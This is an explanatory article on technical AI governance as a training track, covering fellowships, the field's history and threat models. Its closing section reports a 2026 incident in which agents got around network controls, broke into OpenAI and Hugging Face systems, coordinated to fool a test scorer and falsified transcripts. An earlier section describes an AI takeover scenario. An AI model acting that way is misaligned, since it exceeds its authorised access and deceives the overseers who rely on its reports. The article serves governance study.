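# Technical AI governance as a training track for people entering AI safety

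## What technical AI governance means and what a training track is

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of artificial intelligence. A person doing this work might design a way for one government to check another's claims about its data centres, or work out what a safety test must include before a regulator can rely on the result. Since 2023, several fellowships and courses in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, have offered training in technical AI governance. They ask for or teach both engineering and policy skills.

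The definition comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a survey by 33 researchers that appeared online in July 2024 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. "Technical" here covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. "Governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, so it includes a company's policy on when to release a model as well as statutes.

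On their account, such work can serve governance in three ways. It can identify where somebody needs to intervene. For example, a researcher who tracks progress in AI video generation can warn of convincing faked footage before it spreads. It can also help decision-makers assess their options, such as a duty to register a model or a duty to disclose facts about it, because which works better may depend on technical details. Finally, it can create options by supplying mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance. Better methods for testing a model without access to its inner workings, for example, would let independent auditors check far more than they can now.

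The case for the field is that policy has moved faster than the tools it depends on. The usual example is watermarking, which adds a signal to AI output that people cannot perceive but a detector program can. The White House, the G7 and the EU all took up the idea as a way to label AI-generated content. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, recalls that nobody was sure a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. He also doubts that advocates of watermarking text, which anyone can reword, had settled what the watermark was for. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found similar, significant gaps between what governments want to do and the tools that exist.

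### How a model comes to exist, and who has a say in it

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training is the process of finding weights that do this well. In the first phase, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The datasets contain trillions of fragments; FineWeb, a public collection of English text that Reuel and colleagues cite, takes up 45 terabytes. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen material, including people's judgements of which of two answers they prefer, to make it behave more like an assistant. To deploy the model, a company either keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send in requests, or publishes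 them for anyone to download and alter. Most users reach the model through a system that filters what goes in and what comes out. The company keeps changing that system, so a test result from March may no longer apply in June.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Developers of leading models link thousands of these chips into a cluster inside a data centre, which supplies power and cooling. The cluster's speed depends on the links and the chips' memory as well as the chips themselves. Analysts measure the computing power ("compute" for short) used in a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. This total, the training compute, grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Inference, which means serving the finished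 model to users, needs the same sort of hardware. Many developers rent the hardware from a cloud company, which can therefore see some of what its customers are doing. This makes compute an attractive target for regulation, as does the fact that a large data centre is expensive and much easier to notice than an algorithm stored on a disk.

The companies that build the models do much of the governing, because they decide what to test and when to release. Regulators write and enforce binding rules. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, handles export controls on advanced AI chips. AI safety or security institutes (AISIs) are government bodies that test advanced systems, such as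 the UK AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US, write specifications that laws and contracts can refer to. Reuel and colleagues complain that the AI standards these bodies have produced so far often lack the technical detail needed to decide objectively whether a system complies. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, adds private auditors, who check whether regulations are being followed. Governments often rely on them because they are the best way to find people with the right expertise.

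### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the field on a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are things that a government, an auditor or a company needs to be able to do. The targets are what those capacities can be applied to: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | What it allows | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what AI systems can do and what effects they have | Testers try to coax harmful instructions out of a model before its release |
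| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data at a tolerable cost to privacy | An auditor runs tests on a model without ever receiving a copy of its weights |
| Verification | Checking a claim about an AI system or its development | A third party confirms that a model learned from the dataset its developer named |
| Security | Protecting the parts of an AI system from theft, tampering and misuse | A developer guards its weights against a thief inside the company |
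| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into procedures and standards | Officials decide which computations count towards a legal threshold |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and its effects change | Researchers keep a database of accidents that involve AI |

Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Assessment includes finding out what data a model was trained on, while verification includes confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it was trained on a particular dataset.

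Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets, while the other capacities apply to each target separately. For compute, assessment means working out which chip specifications matter for training large models, so that an export rule can cover only those chips. Access means giving researchers outside industry a share of publicly funded computing. Verification includes establishing where a chip is after export, and one proposal is to time its replies to a network of trusted servers. Security includes enclosures that wipe a chip's secrets when somebody opens them. The survey lists 101 example research questions across the whole grid, with a guide to which of them suit people from cryptography, hardware engineering, statistics and other backgrounds.

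Operationalisation is the row that best shows why anyone would train the two kinds of skill together. Bucknall gives the example of a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models whose training used more than a set amount of compute. Engineers can propose several ways of counting compute, each of which captures a different set of models, but only the policymakers can say whether they meant to cover a few models or many. The engineers then revise the count to fit that answer, so someone involved has to understand both the technical and the policy side.

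Many of the tools on the grid are hypothetical, and Reuel and colleagues do not claim that anyone can build them. Some of the aims also conflict. For example, giving outsiders more access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. A chip that reports on its own use could expose a secret training run, but it could also let a state watch people who are doing nothing wrong. Reuel and colleagues say explicitly that solving every problem in the survey would not solve AI governance.

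### Fellowships, streams, mentors and short courses

A fellowship is a paid research placement under a mentor, usually lasting 8 to 12 weeks. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, ERA fellows receive £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge, England, and each completes a research project. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, planned a fellowship for early 2026 with eight weeks of mostly remote work at $1,200 a week (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*).

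The mentor is an experienced researcher who guides the project but doesn't run it. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows have a one-hour weekly call with an outside expert. A research manager on ERA's staff keeps the project on track. Fellows finish with a presentation and a written output, which may be a policy brief, a technical report, or code with tests. MATS, a larger fellowship in Berkeley and London, also requires at least an hour a week with a mentor, and fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

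A stream is a part of a fellowship with its own subject and mentors, and its breadth varies by programme. ERA has three streams, typically with 8 to 12 fellows in each. At MATS, a stream is one research agenda under one or a few mentors, and a track is a broad area containing many streams. "Track" can also mean a kind of training that several programmes offer, and there are three tracks in this sense. The alignment track trains people in technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. The policy track covers law, institutions, diplomacy and policy analysis, and requires no technical research. The hybrid track, which includes technical AI governance, calls for or teaches both technical and policy skills.

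A short course involves reading and discussion, with little or no original research. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course, which 80,000 Hours recommends, takes six days full time, or longer alongside a job. At the other extreme, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance.

### A software engineer chooses

Suppose a software engineer has run cloud services for six years. She has read that AI models are getting good at breaking into computer networks, and she wants to work on that danger full time. ERA's three streams illustrate her options fairly clearly.

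In the technical safety stream, ERA's version of the alignment track, she would run experiments on models. She might measure how well a model can attack a network when a skilled person tries to elicit that ability, or build a monitor that detects when a model is evading oversight. In the governance stream, she would write no code. She might compare what different companies promise to do when a model becomes dangerous, or study which powers a regulator would need to enforce those promises. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* also offers this kind of work. Fellows spend three months on a project of their choice, alongside a seminar series.

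In the technical AI governance stream, her question might be how a cloud company can show, without opening its customers' files, that nobody used its chips for a large unreported training run. This is close to what she already knows. Reuel and colleagues include verifying compute workloads in their list for software engineers, along with preventing model theft and making evaluations cheaper to run.

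80,000 Hours warns that these jobs pay well below what the same skills earn in industry, and that some involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building anything. It also thinks people overestimate the technical depth that many of the roles need. If the engineer would miss building things, the alignment track is probably the safer choice. If it bothers her that people who have never worked with a compute cluster write the rules, the hybrid track fits her better than either of the others.

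She has to read the stream descriptions to find the work she wants, though, because the track names are not a reliable guide. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advertisement for that year's summer round, lists technical governance as a track. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, for winter 2027, lists seven tracks, none with that name. Evaluations now come under the Empirical track. Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman's stream on how to check that the use of AI compute complies with policy appears under both the Policy and Governance track and the Systems Security track.

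### Where the field ends

The shifting labels reflect a real disagreement about scope, mostly over dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do things such as attack a network or help make a weapon. In a talk with the same title as the survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2024) acknowledges that several definitions were possible and that the group settled on one.

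A broad definition of technical AI governance includes all such testing. 80,000 Hours classes it as auditing and names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a leader. *Techies Wanted*, an essay that urges people with science and engineering backgrounds to move into AI policy, lists evaluations first among its technical research directions. The argument for this is that no rule about dangerous abilities can work until somebody can measure them.

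The narrow reading defines technical AI governance by its purpose. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) counts only technical work that contributes mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed, and distinguishes it from progress on technical safety problems. The definition is looser than it looks, since a footnote also includes knowledge that helps decision-makers find better interventions, and a later update adds model evaluations as a category that the original had underplayed or missed. ERA applies something like the narrow reading in practice. It puts eliciting dangerous capabilities in its technical safety stream, and auditing, monitoring and standards in its hybrid stream.

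Reuel and colleagues also classify work by its purpose. They exclude work that directly improves the safety of AI systems unless it supports governance, and they acknowledge that their security category is close to that boundary. For example, the survey includes research on models that resist harmful modification because such models would give more options to a policymaker worried about published weights. MATS's *Stephen Casper*, the description of one mentor's stream, classifies the same research as technical AI governance without qualification, while MATS's *Mauricio Baker* lists projects on verifying treaties, which clearly belong to technical AI governance.

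Purpose seems the better criterion, but it classifies people by how their results are used. If the engineer writes a hacking test so that developers can train the ability away, she is doing alignment research. If she specifies how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and what the report must contain, so that a regulator can compare two companies' scores, she is doing technical AI governance, though much of the code may be identical. The label can also change later, if a ministry adopts a test that was written for someone else. Any headcount of the field is imprecise for the same reason. The wide reading includes an organisation like METR, while the narrow one excludes a good part of its work.

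## How the training tracks came about, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, newcomers to AI safety usually heard of two kinds of work: technical research on alignment and non-technical work on policy. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* argued that this left out a third kind, engineering whose main use is to make governance succeed. One expert in the area guessed that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people were doing this work full-time, counting only those who focused on especially large-scale risks. By 2026, several fellowships had streams for it. Governments had wanted the work done long before fellowships could teach it, because there were very few mentors.

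### The 2022 list

The essay's argument starts with enforcement. An agreement between two countries not to train models above a certain size is worth little unless each can catch the other cheating soon enough to matter. But neither will accept a system that is very expensive or that lets inspectors leave with its military or commercial secrets. Somebody has to design a method that works and that both sides can tolerate, and much of that work is engineering. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses a broad range of equipment to check that countries keep to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

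Much of the essay's list consists of tools for catching violators. Engineers could put devices on network switches to detect unusually large training runs, or counters on chips to record how many computations the chips have done. They could train models to find secret data centres in satellite images. People who know about heat and electromagnetism could look, perhaps from a nearby road, for the signals hidden chips give off. The hardware ideas were speculative, and the essay labels them so.

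The list also includes information security, partly because a thief might deploy an unsafe model and partly because a developer that expects a theft might rush to release its own model first. It includes forecasting, which helps regulators choose the numbers in their rules, and technical standards, which would let competing companies agree on precautions without breaking antitrust law. People with the right expertise could also fund, manage or advise the engineers. A later update added AI control, which means overseeing and constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and cooperative AI, which tries to design systems that avoid harmful coordination failures.

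People persuaded by all this got little practical advice. They could take an introductory course in engineering or security, try a small project on the side, or email people who had written relevant papers. A grantmaker might pay for some self-study. Those who wanted to coordinate could write to a Google Groups address.

BlueDot Impact republished the essay with an April 2023 update, which estimated that the field had grown to about 18 to 25 people. Most of the growth came from ARC Evals (the evaluations team that later became METR) and Epoch (which studies trends in AI). The field still had no more than a handful of hardware engineers. Both headcounts are rough guesses, and the second depends heavily on whether testing models counts as technical AI governance. If ARC Evals is excluded, the field may have grown very little.

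### Rules that needed engineers

Governments had meanwhile started to act. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute, and in November 2023 the UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes. These steps created technical work. Officials had to decide which chips the export rules should cover, find out where the chips went, and find a way to check whether developers had reported everything. The institutes needed people who could test models.

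MATS's *AI Governance*, a list of mentors and projects from when the order was in force, shows that the reporting rule gave trainees work. One mentor was Timothy Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. He had degrees in political science and aerospace engineering and had worked as a machine-learning engineer. The order required developers to report, and Fist thought cloud companies should also report their customers' largest training runs, as an independent check.

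Cloud companies deliberately see little of what their customers run. Fist's first project was therefore about whether a company could still tell pretraining from fine-tuning, inference, or work unrelated to deep learning. A follow-up dealt with the case of a customer adding noise to hide what it was doing.

Another project was about ways developers could evade the threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above a certain size, customers who wanted to avoid attention split their payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly pass a partly trained model from one cloud account to the next so that no single account crossed the threshold. Fist wanted fellows to find other such tricks and ways to detect them. He also proposed work on chip identity numbers that nobody can fake, which would help officials trace smuggled chips and so is more relevant to the export controls than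 to the order.

The other mentor was Nico Miailhe, whose work included implementing the EU's AI Act. He wanted to develop a test of models' reasoning that could inform safety rules. He asked for at least two or three years' experience in AI governance. This requirement ruled out most of the people a training programme might hope to bring into the field.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Anyone who had built a tool around its reporting requirement lost their most immediate user, which is a risk of training people for a particular rule. Training in the subject continued, however, and MATS later offered a stream on compute governance that covers data-centre inspections, export controls and distributed training, which spreads a single run across several sites.

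The new institutes affected training mainly by hiring. By 2024 at least two former MATS fellows worked at the UK institute, and MATS wanted to help the US institute recruit too. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, had left the research centre he founded to join the US institute.

### MATS looks for mentors

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and most of its mentors worked on alignment. It tried to add governance early on. For the winter of 2022–23 it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, but neither took on fellows after the initial training phase. For summer 2023 MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, but only one was interested in mentoring. It tried again the following winter with little success.

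MATS made a bigger attempt ahead of the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, contacting 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security and asking them to spread the word. Seven more people expressed interest. Of the about 39 mentors in the summer 2024 programme, four were governance mentors, or six counting two who mostly worked on value alignment.

MATS had enough money for its summer plans, but its co-director, Ryan Kidd, thought it was held back because fellowships at GovAI, ERA, Horizon and the think tanks RAND and IAPS were already making good use of the people who could mentor. He also thought MATS's image might put governance researchers off. Its name included "alignment", and it worked in Berkeley among the longtermist and rationalist communities, which had worried about AI risk long before governments did. MATS was considering ways to support researchers who didn't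 want that association.

If the mentors were busy at other fellowships, people were still getting trained elsewhere, and the gap at MATS did the field little harm. If the image was the problem, some researchers who would have mentored at MATS may have mentored nobody. The recruitment figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is true, and both may well be.

A critic who worked in AI policy thought MATS was shifting too slowly. When MATS surveyed its fellows for a careers fair, the employers that interested them most were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd pointed out that most fellows were working on research agendas whose leading teams were at those companies. The critic replied that MATS chooses the mentors and the fellows, so it strongly influences what the fellows want. ERA, by contrast, had planned for two thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance or technical governance.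 The critic also argued that the big AI companies can attract and pay good researchers far more easily than governments can, so a training programme adds less by supplying researchers to those companies.

A MATS mentor from Google DeepMind, who admitted his bias, thought it reasonable that few fellows put the government institutes first. The institutes mostly did evaluations, but only 18% of the previous cohort's research was on evaluations and demonstrations. Another 44% was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and he considered the companies' teams some of the best places to do that.

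Kidd also asked whether the jobs existed. A hybrid track makes sense only if enough employers want people with both governance and technical skills. Employers might want governance researchers with technical experience, in which case someone had to provide that experience. Or they might give most roles to experienced policy people, leaving few jobs for fellows from a junior programme. Nobody in the exchange could tell him which was true.

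I would not treat the shortage of mentors as the whole story.

According to MATS, 87 prospective mentors applied for the winter 2025 cohort and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when there were places for about 80. This gave MATS enough choice to cut the share of interpretability and add more evaluations, oversight and control. MATS does not say how many of the 87 worked on governance, but if only a few did, Kidd's explanation still applied. However, *Apply to MATS 7.0*, the call for that cohort, accepted policy research or a background suited to governance in place of postgraduate technical research.

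### MIRI changes direction

MIRI moved much further toward governance than MATS did. It had spent most of its existence on the theory of how to make very capable AI safe, but came to think that this research was unlikely to succeed in time and that governments would have to halt the most dangerous AI development. By 2024 two former MATS fellows, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, were exploring a new focus on technical governance there. Barnett had previously done alignment research at MIRI. Kidd was excited about the new work but would have liked the old research to continue too.

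The change gave the hybrid track some of the teachers it lacked. In December 2025 Brewer and Barnett announced the MIRI team's own fellowship, in which fellows spend the first week choosing a project from those the team has already scoped. Thiergart now mentors in the Systems Security track at MATS. Another mentor there, Gabriel Kulp, was a fellow at RAND, where he worked on hardware-enabled mechanisms and on verifying international agreements, according to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*. Some of the people trained by the early programmes have come back as mentors, which suggests how the shortage of 2023 could ease, though three careers are not much evidence.

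### ERA names a stream

ERA, originally the Existential Risks Alliance, concentrated on AI safety and governance in 2024, in collaboration with research centres at the University of Cambridge. Its fellows were working on technical governance by that summer. By summer 2025 it was also a named stream. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2025* listed it as one of three areas, and ERA advertised three streams for an eight-week programme from 29 June to 24 August.

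Reuel and colleagues published their survey in July 2024, about a year before ERA ran the three named streams. It gave organisers a definition and a long list of possible projects, which must have made a stream easier to describe to applicants. But the idea can't have originated with the survey, since ERA and MIRI were both using the term "technical governance" before it appeared.

Open Philanthropy, which had also supported ERA in April 2024, recommended a grant to ERA of £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) in 2025 for two research fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. The money came under "capacity building", which for a funder like this means increasing the number of people who can work on a problem. This was a big change from 2022, when the advice was to ask a grantmaker to cover some self-study.

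The grant is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the hybrid track in particular, because Open Philanthropy gives no breakdown of the sum and the fellowships also train people in alignment and policy. Only the conference was specifically about technical AI governance. One funder's decision is also little evidence of whether employers want the graduates.

The *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* still offers the same three tracks, but it now lasts ten weeks and is open to entrepreneurs as well as researchers. ERA plans to accept about 30 to 35 fellows across all three.

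### Conferences, courses and a career guide

Researchers in the field also began to get places to present their work. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main academic meetings on AI, hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in 2025. Soder and Wei proposed another in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, arguing that interest was growing and the field still had no regular venue of its own. They define the subject in almost the same words as Reuel and colleagues. Their examples, which are evaluations, safeguards and access controls, are closer to the broad reading of the field than to the narrow one.

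The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative set up its Technical AI Governance Programme with the university's engineering department. It calls training in technical AI governance "chronically underdeveloped". The Initiative offers such training, so it has an interest in saying this, but the recruitment record at MATS supports the claim, at least up to 2024.

Some ways into the field are much shorter. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* invited people to build tools for international AI governance alongside more than 500 participants around the world. The London gathering drew ten. An event like this lets people test their interest without a long commitment, although it can't replace months with a mentor. The 80,000 Hours guide serves people at an even earlier stage. Readers choosing a career now find technical governance presented as an option in its own right, whereas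 in 2022 they would have needed to come across the essay.

### Where MATS's Technical Governance track went

MATS had a Technical Governance track by its summer 2026 round. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* preserves a copy of MATS's page from 20 March 2026, which lists five tracks: Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Theory, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. The summer programme was the largest MATS had run, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks for the next round, but not Technical Governance or Compute Infrastructure. MATS's summer page now shows the same seven tracks.

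MATS describes only two of the seven tracks, Founding and Field-Building and Biosecurity, as both running for the first time, so the other five seem to continue the work of the old five, arranged differently. MATS does not explain the change, so the pairings below are inferred from what each track covers.

| Summer 2026 | Closest match in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Empirical |
| Theory | Theory |
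| Policy and Strategy | Policy and Governance; Strategy and Forecasting |
| Technical Governance | Policy and Governance, with some work in Systems Security |
| Compute Infrastructure | Systems Security |

The stream descriptions support this reading. In autumn 2026, the Policy and Governance track at MATS included a stream on "impact-oriented technical AI governance research" and Mauricio Baker's stream on verifying AI treaties. Baker's stream also appeared in the Systems Security track, which covers protecting model weights, checking how people use compute, and the technical parts of enforcing export controls.

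MATS merged most of technical governance into a wider Policy and Governance track and placed the hardware and security side in Systems Security. The tracks are now divided by applicants' skills. Policy and Governance is for people who reason rigorously and write clearly, with suitable backgrounds ranging from law and economics to journalism and computer science. Systems Security is for people with deep knowledge of a subject such as cryptography, chip design or low-level software, and machine-learning expertise is a bonus.

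This suits someone who is clearly an engineer or a policy analyst, but it is less helpful to the person in between, for whom the old track was named. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* offers up to $16,000 a month of compute for technical work and up to $8,000 for non-technical work, but it applies the distinction to tracks in one place and to streams in another. A fellow who joins Policy and Governance to build a verification tool would need to ask which limit applies.

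The old name still appears on mentors' profiles, where it covers a wide range of work. It is on the profiles of Kulp, who studies how to secure AI data centres against the most sophisticated attackers, and Pegah Maham, a policy development manager at Google DeepMind. According to MATS's *Pegah Maham*, her stream begins with threat models and scenarios for losing control of advanced AI, and may go on to include proposing best practices for assessing and reducing the risk. A fellow could do much of that without writing code.

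## The dangers that the training is meant to address

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. A trainee can use one to look for a step that a rule or tool could interrupt, and to work out what she would need to know to build it. Five threat models recur in the programmes' advertisements and in the research the programmes draw on. They rest on different assumptions, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

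### AI that escapes human control

MIRI's technical governance team has described this danger in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training adjusts a model's weights automatically. No engineer chooses the model's goals or can determine them afterwards. In the paper's scenario, developers make models better at pursuing goals over long tasks, until AI systems can do most of the research that improves AI. Within months or a few years, that research produces artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If the ASI's goals don't include human survival, it takes control, perhaps to stop people building a rival or as a side effect of doing something else, and humans don't get a second attempt.

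The evidence for the early steps is fairly good. Current models sometimes cheat on their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The later steps are inference, and Scher and colleagues say that they do not fully defend their view that alignment research will come too late. They argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. The argument also depends on the halt working. A halt that stopped everyone except one secret project could leave the least cautious developer in front, and Scher and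 colleagues accept that world leaders might one day have to weigh that risk.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China ban training runs above a set size, monitor smaller ones, and outlaw research that makes dangerous AI cheaper to train. These restrictions could last for decades. The paper estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The plan depends on verification because neither government would take the other's word. The paper concedes that under the plan the US would lose its lead, industry would suffer and useful technology would be delayed, and that the political will for it does not exist. It therefore asks first for an "Off Switch",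 the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if governments later decide to.

The best time to prevent a catastrophe is before training, because once a model that can cause one exists, governments have to control every computer that might run it. Of the eight example projects that Brewer and Barnett offered MIRI's fellows, about half need engineering. One is to find signals that distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when the owner of the chips is trying to hide the training. Another is to limit the data links between groups of chips so that nobody can join them into a larger cluster. The rest, such as working out whether a US president has the power to halt AI development, need law, history or political judgement.

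The plan assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips. If better algorithms let people train it on ordinary computers, monitoring data centres would achieve little. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

### Racing between states and between companies

In Barnett and Scher's account, racing makes other dangers worse. Two governments might both prefer that they slow down together, but if neither could see what the other was doing in its data centres, each would keep going in case the other did. Each would then take the other's progress as proof that it was right. Companies face the same problem. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Developers in a hurry have less time to test their systems or notice signs of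 danger. The race could also end in war if one government attacks because it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Governance could break this chain by letting each side see that the other is holding back. Declaring chips is not enough, because the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. A trainee needs to design checks that satisfy a suspicious opponent, which takes engineering and some knowledge of past arms-control talks. Work on the risk of war takes other skills. Participants in one MATS stream study how states' beliefs about each other's AI could lead to escalation, and what happens when AI becomes part of nuclear command and control. Applicants are expected to have some background in subjects such as national security or game theory.

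All this assumes that distrust keeps the race going. If each government would rather win than have both sides stop, even a perfect inspection system will only show each that the other is still racing. Verification would then help only if it came with penalties, or after someone had persuaded a government to prefer that both sides stop.

*The scramble*, an essay on how governments might slow frontier AI, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. It expresses doubt that a president who had just become serious about superintelligence would accept such a slow process. If that is right, a method that is still only a research proposal at that point will be of little use. This is a good reason to train people early, although much of what they build may never be used.

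### Misuse and stolen weights

A model with no goals of its own can still be dangerous if it can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A person who wants to do that could get past the filters on the developer's service, download the weights if the developer has published them, or steal them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back.

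Companies could check who their customers are, keep dangerous models unpublished and guard the weights. Fellows can train for the last of these in MATS's stream *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, where they help build a prototype data centre at Security Level 5, meaning it should withstand priority attacks by nation states. They might test the building's components by hand, cut computers off from outside networks and measure how much this slows the researchers who use them, or work with NIST on standards. Applicants need at least three years in security engineering or a closely related field and must have led a technical project. The stream therefore retrains experienced engineers, and a recent graduate would probably have to start elsewhere.

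Theft also makes the other dangers worse, because every additional group with a leading model has to agree to any pause.

The case for weight security depends on thieves having no easier way to get the same abilities. If an equally capable model is free to download, there is little point in breaking into a data centre. The wider case for controlling access assumes that defence can't keep up with attack. Scher and colleagues think this is true of biological weapons. They are less certain about computer networks, where defenders might win eventually, but they expect a period when AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet used AI to protect.

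### Concentrated power and gradual disempowerment

Two MATS streams deal with harms that could occur even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. One of them, *Dave Banerjee*, is about a government whose agencies adopt AI and begin to act faster than the legislature can follow. In this scenario, Congress still has its legal powers but learns what the executive has done too late to use them. Banerjee suggests AI auditors that could check agencies' work for Congress while protecting private information. This would take both technical work, to build the auditors, and legal work, to determine what Congress is entitled to see. Another proposal, from a LawAI commentary, would mainly need lawyers. Under it, Congress would prohibit certain government uses of AI by default and then vote on each exception, after seeing a description of the system, its guardrails and its authorised users.

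Gradual disempowerment is slower and may happen without anyone intending harm. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a future in which AI can do the work of even the most talented people, so capital and control over AI matter far more than labour. Governments and companies then have less reason to invest in people, and most of humanity loses its influence. The MATS document *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* lists three possible projects for fellows: turning the argument into a model with trackable quantities, looking for more durable answers to mass unemployment than a universal basic income, and finding technical ways to prolong the "centaur period", in which a person working with AI does better than AI alone.

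The chain depends on the assumption that the powerful look after other people largely because they need their work. The name plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with oil money to neglect their citizens. But Norway has a great deal of oil and a generous welfare state, so institutions make a difference. It's also hard to say where governance would apply, because nobody need break a rule. The useful skills are mostly those of an economist or a political scientist. Newcomers may never study the subject, since it is one of several options in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, on pathways to harm.

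### Agents that act outside their authorised scope

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this. An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity.

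OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks.

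The incident fits a mundane threat model. Training rewards an agent for succeeding, sometimes even when it cheats. The agent then meets a task it can't do, tries riskier methods, and shares what it finds with other agents, and nobody stops it. OpenAI had chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

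A useful rule would specify which internal tests a company must monitor, who can stop a test, and whom the company must tell afterwards. Whoever drafts it has to understand how companies run these tests. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registering autonomous agents and giving them identities, which could help officials trace an agent in public use to its owner. These measures would probably have done little here, because OpenAI never meant these agents to leave the test.

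Investigating AI incidents is a skill in itself. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, leaving out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. There was so much material that the team had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take months. Such work also assumes that the records are accurate, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

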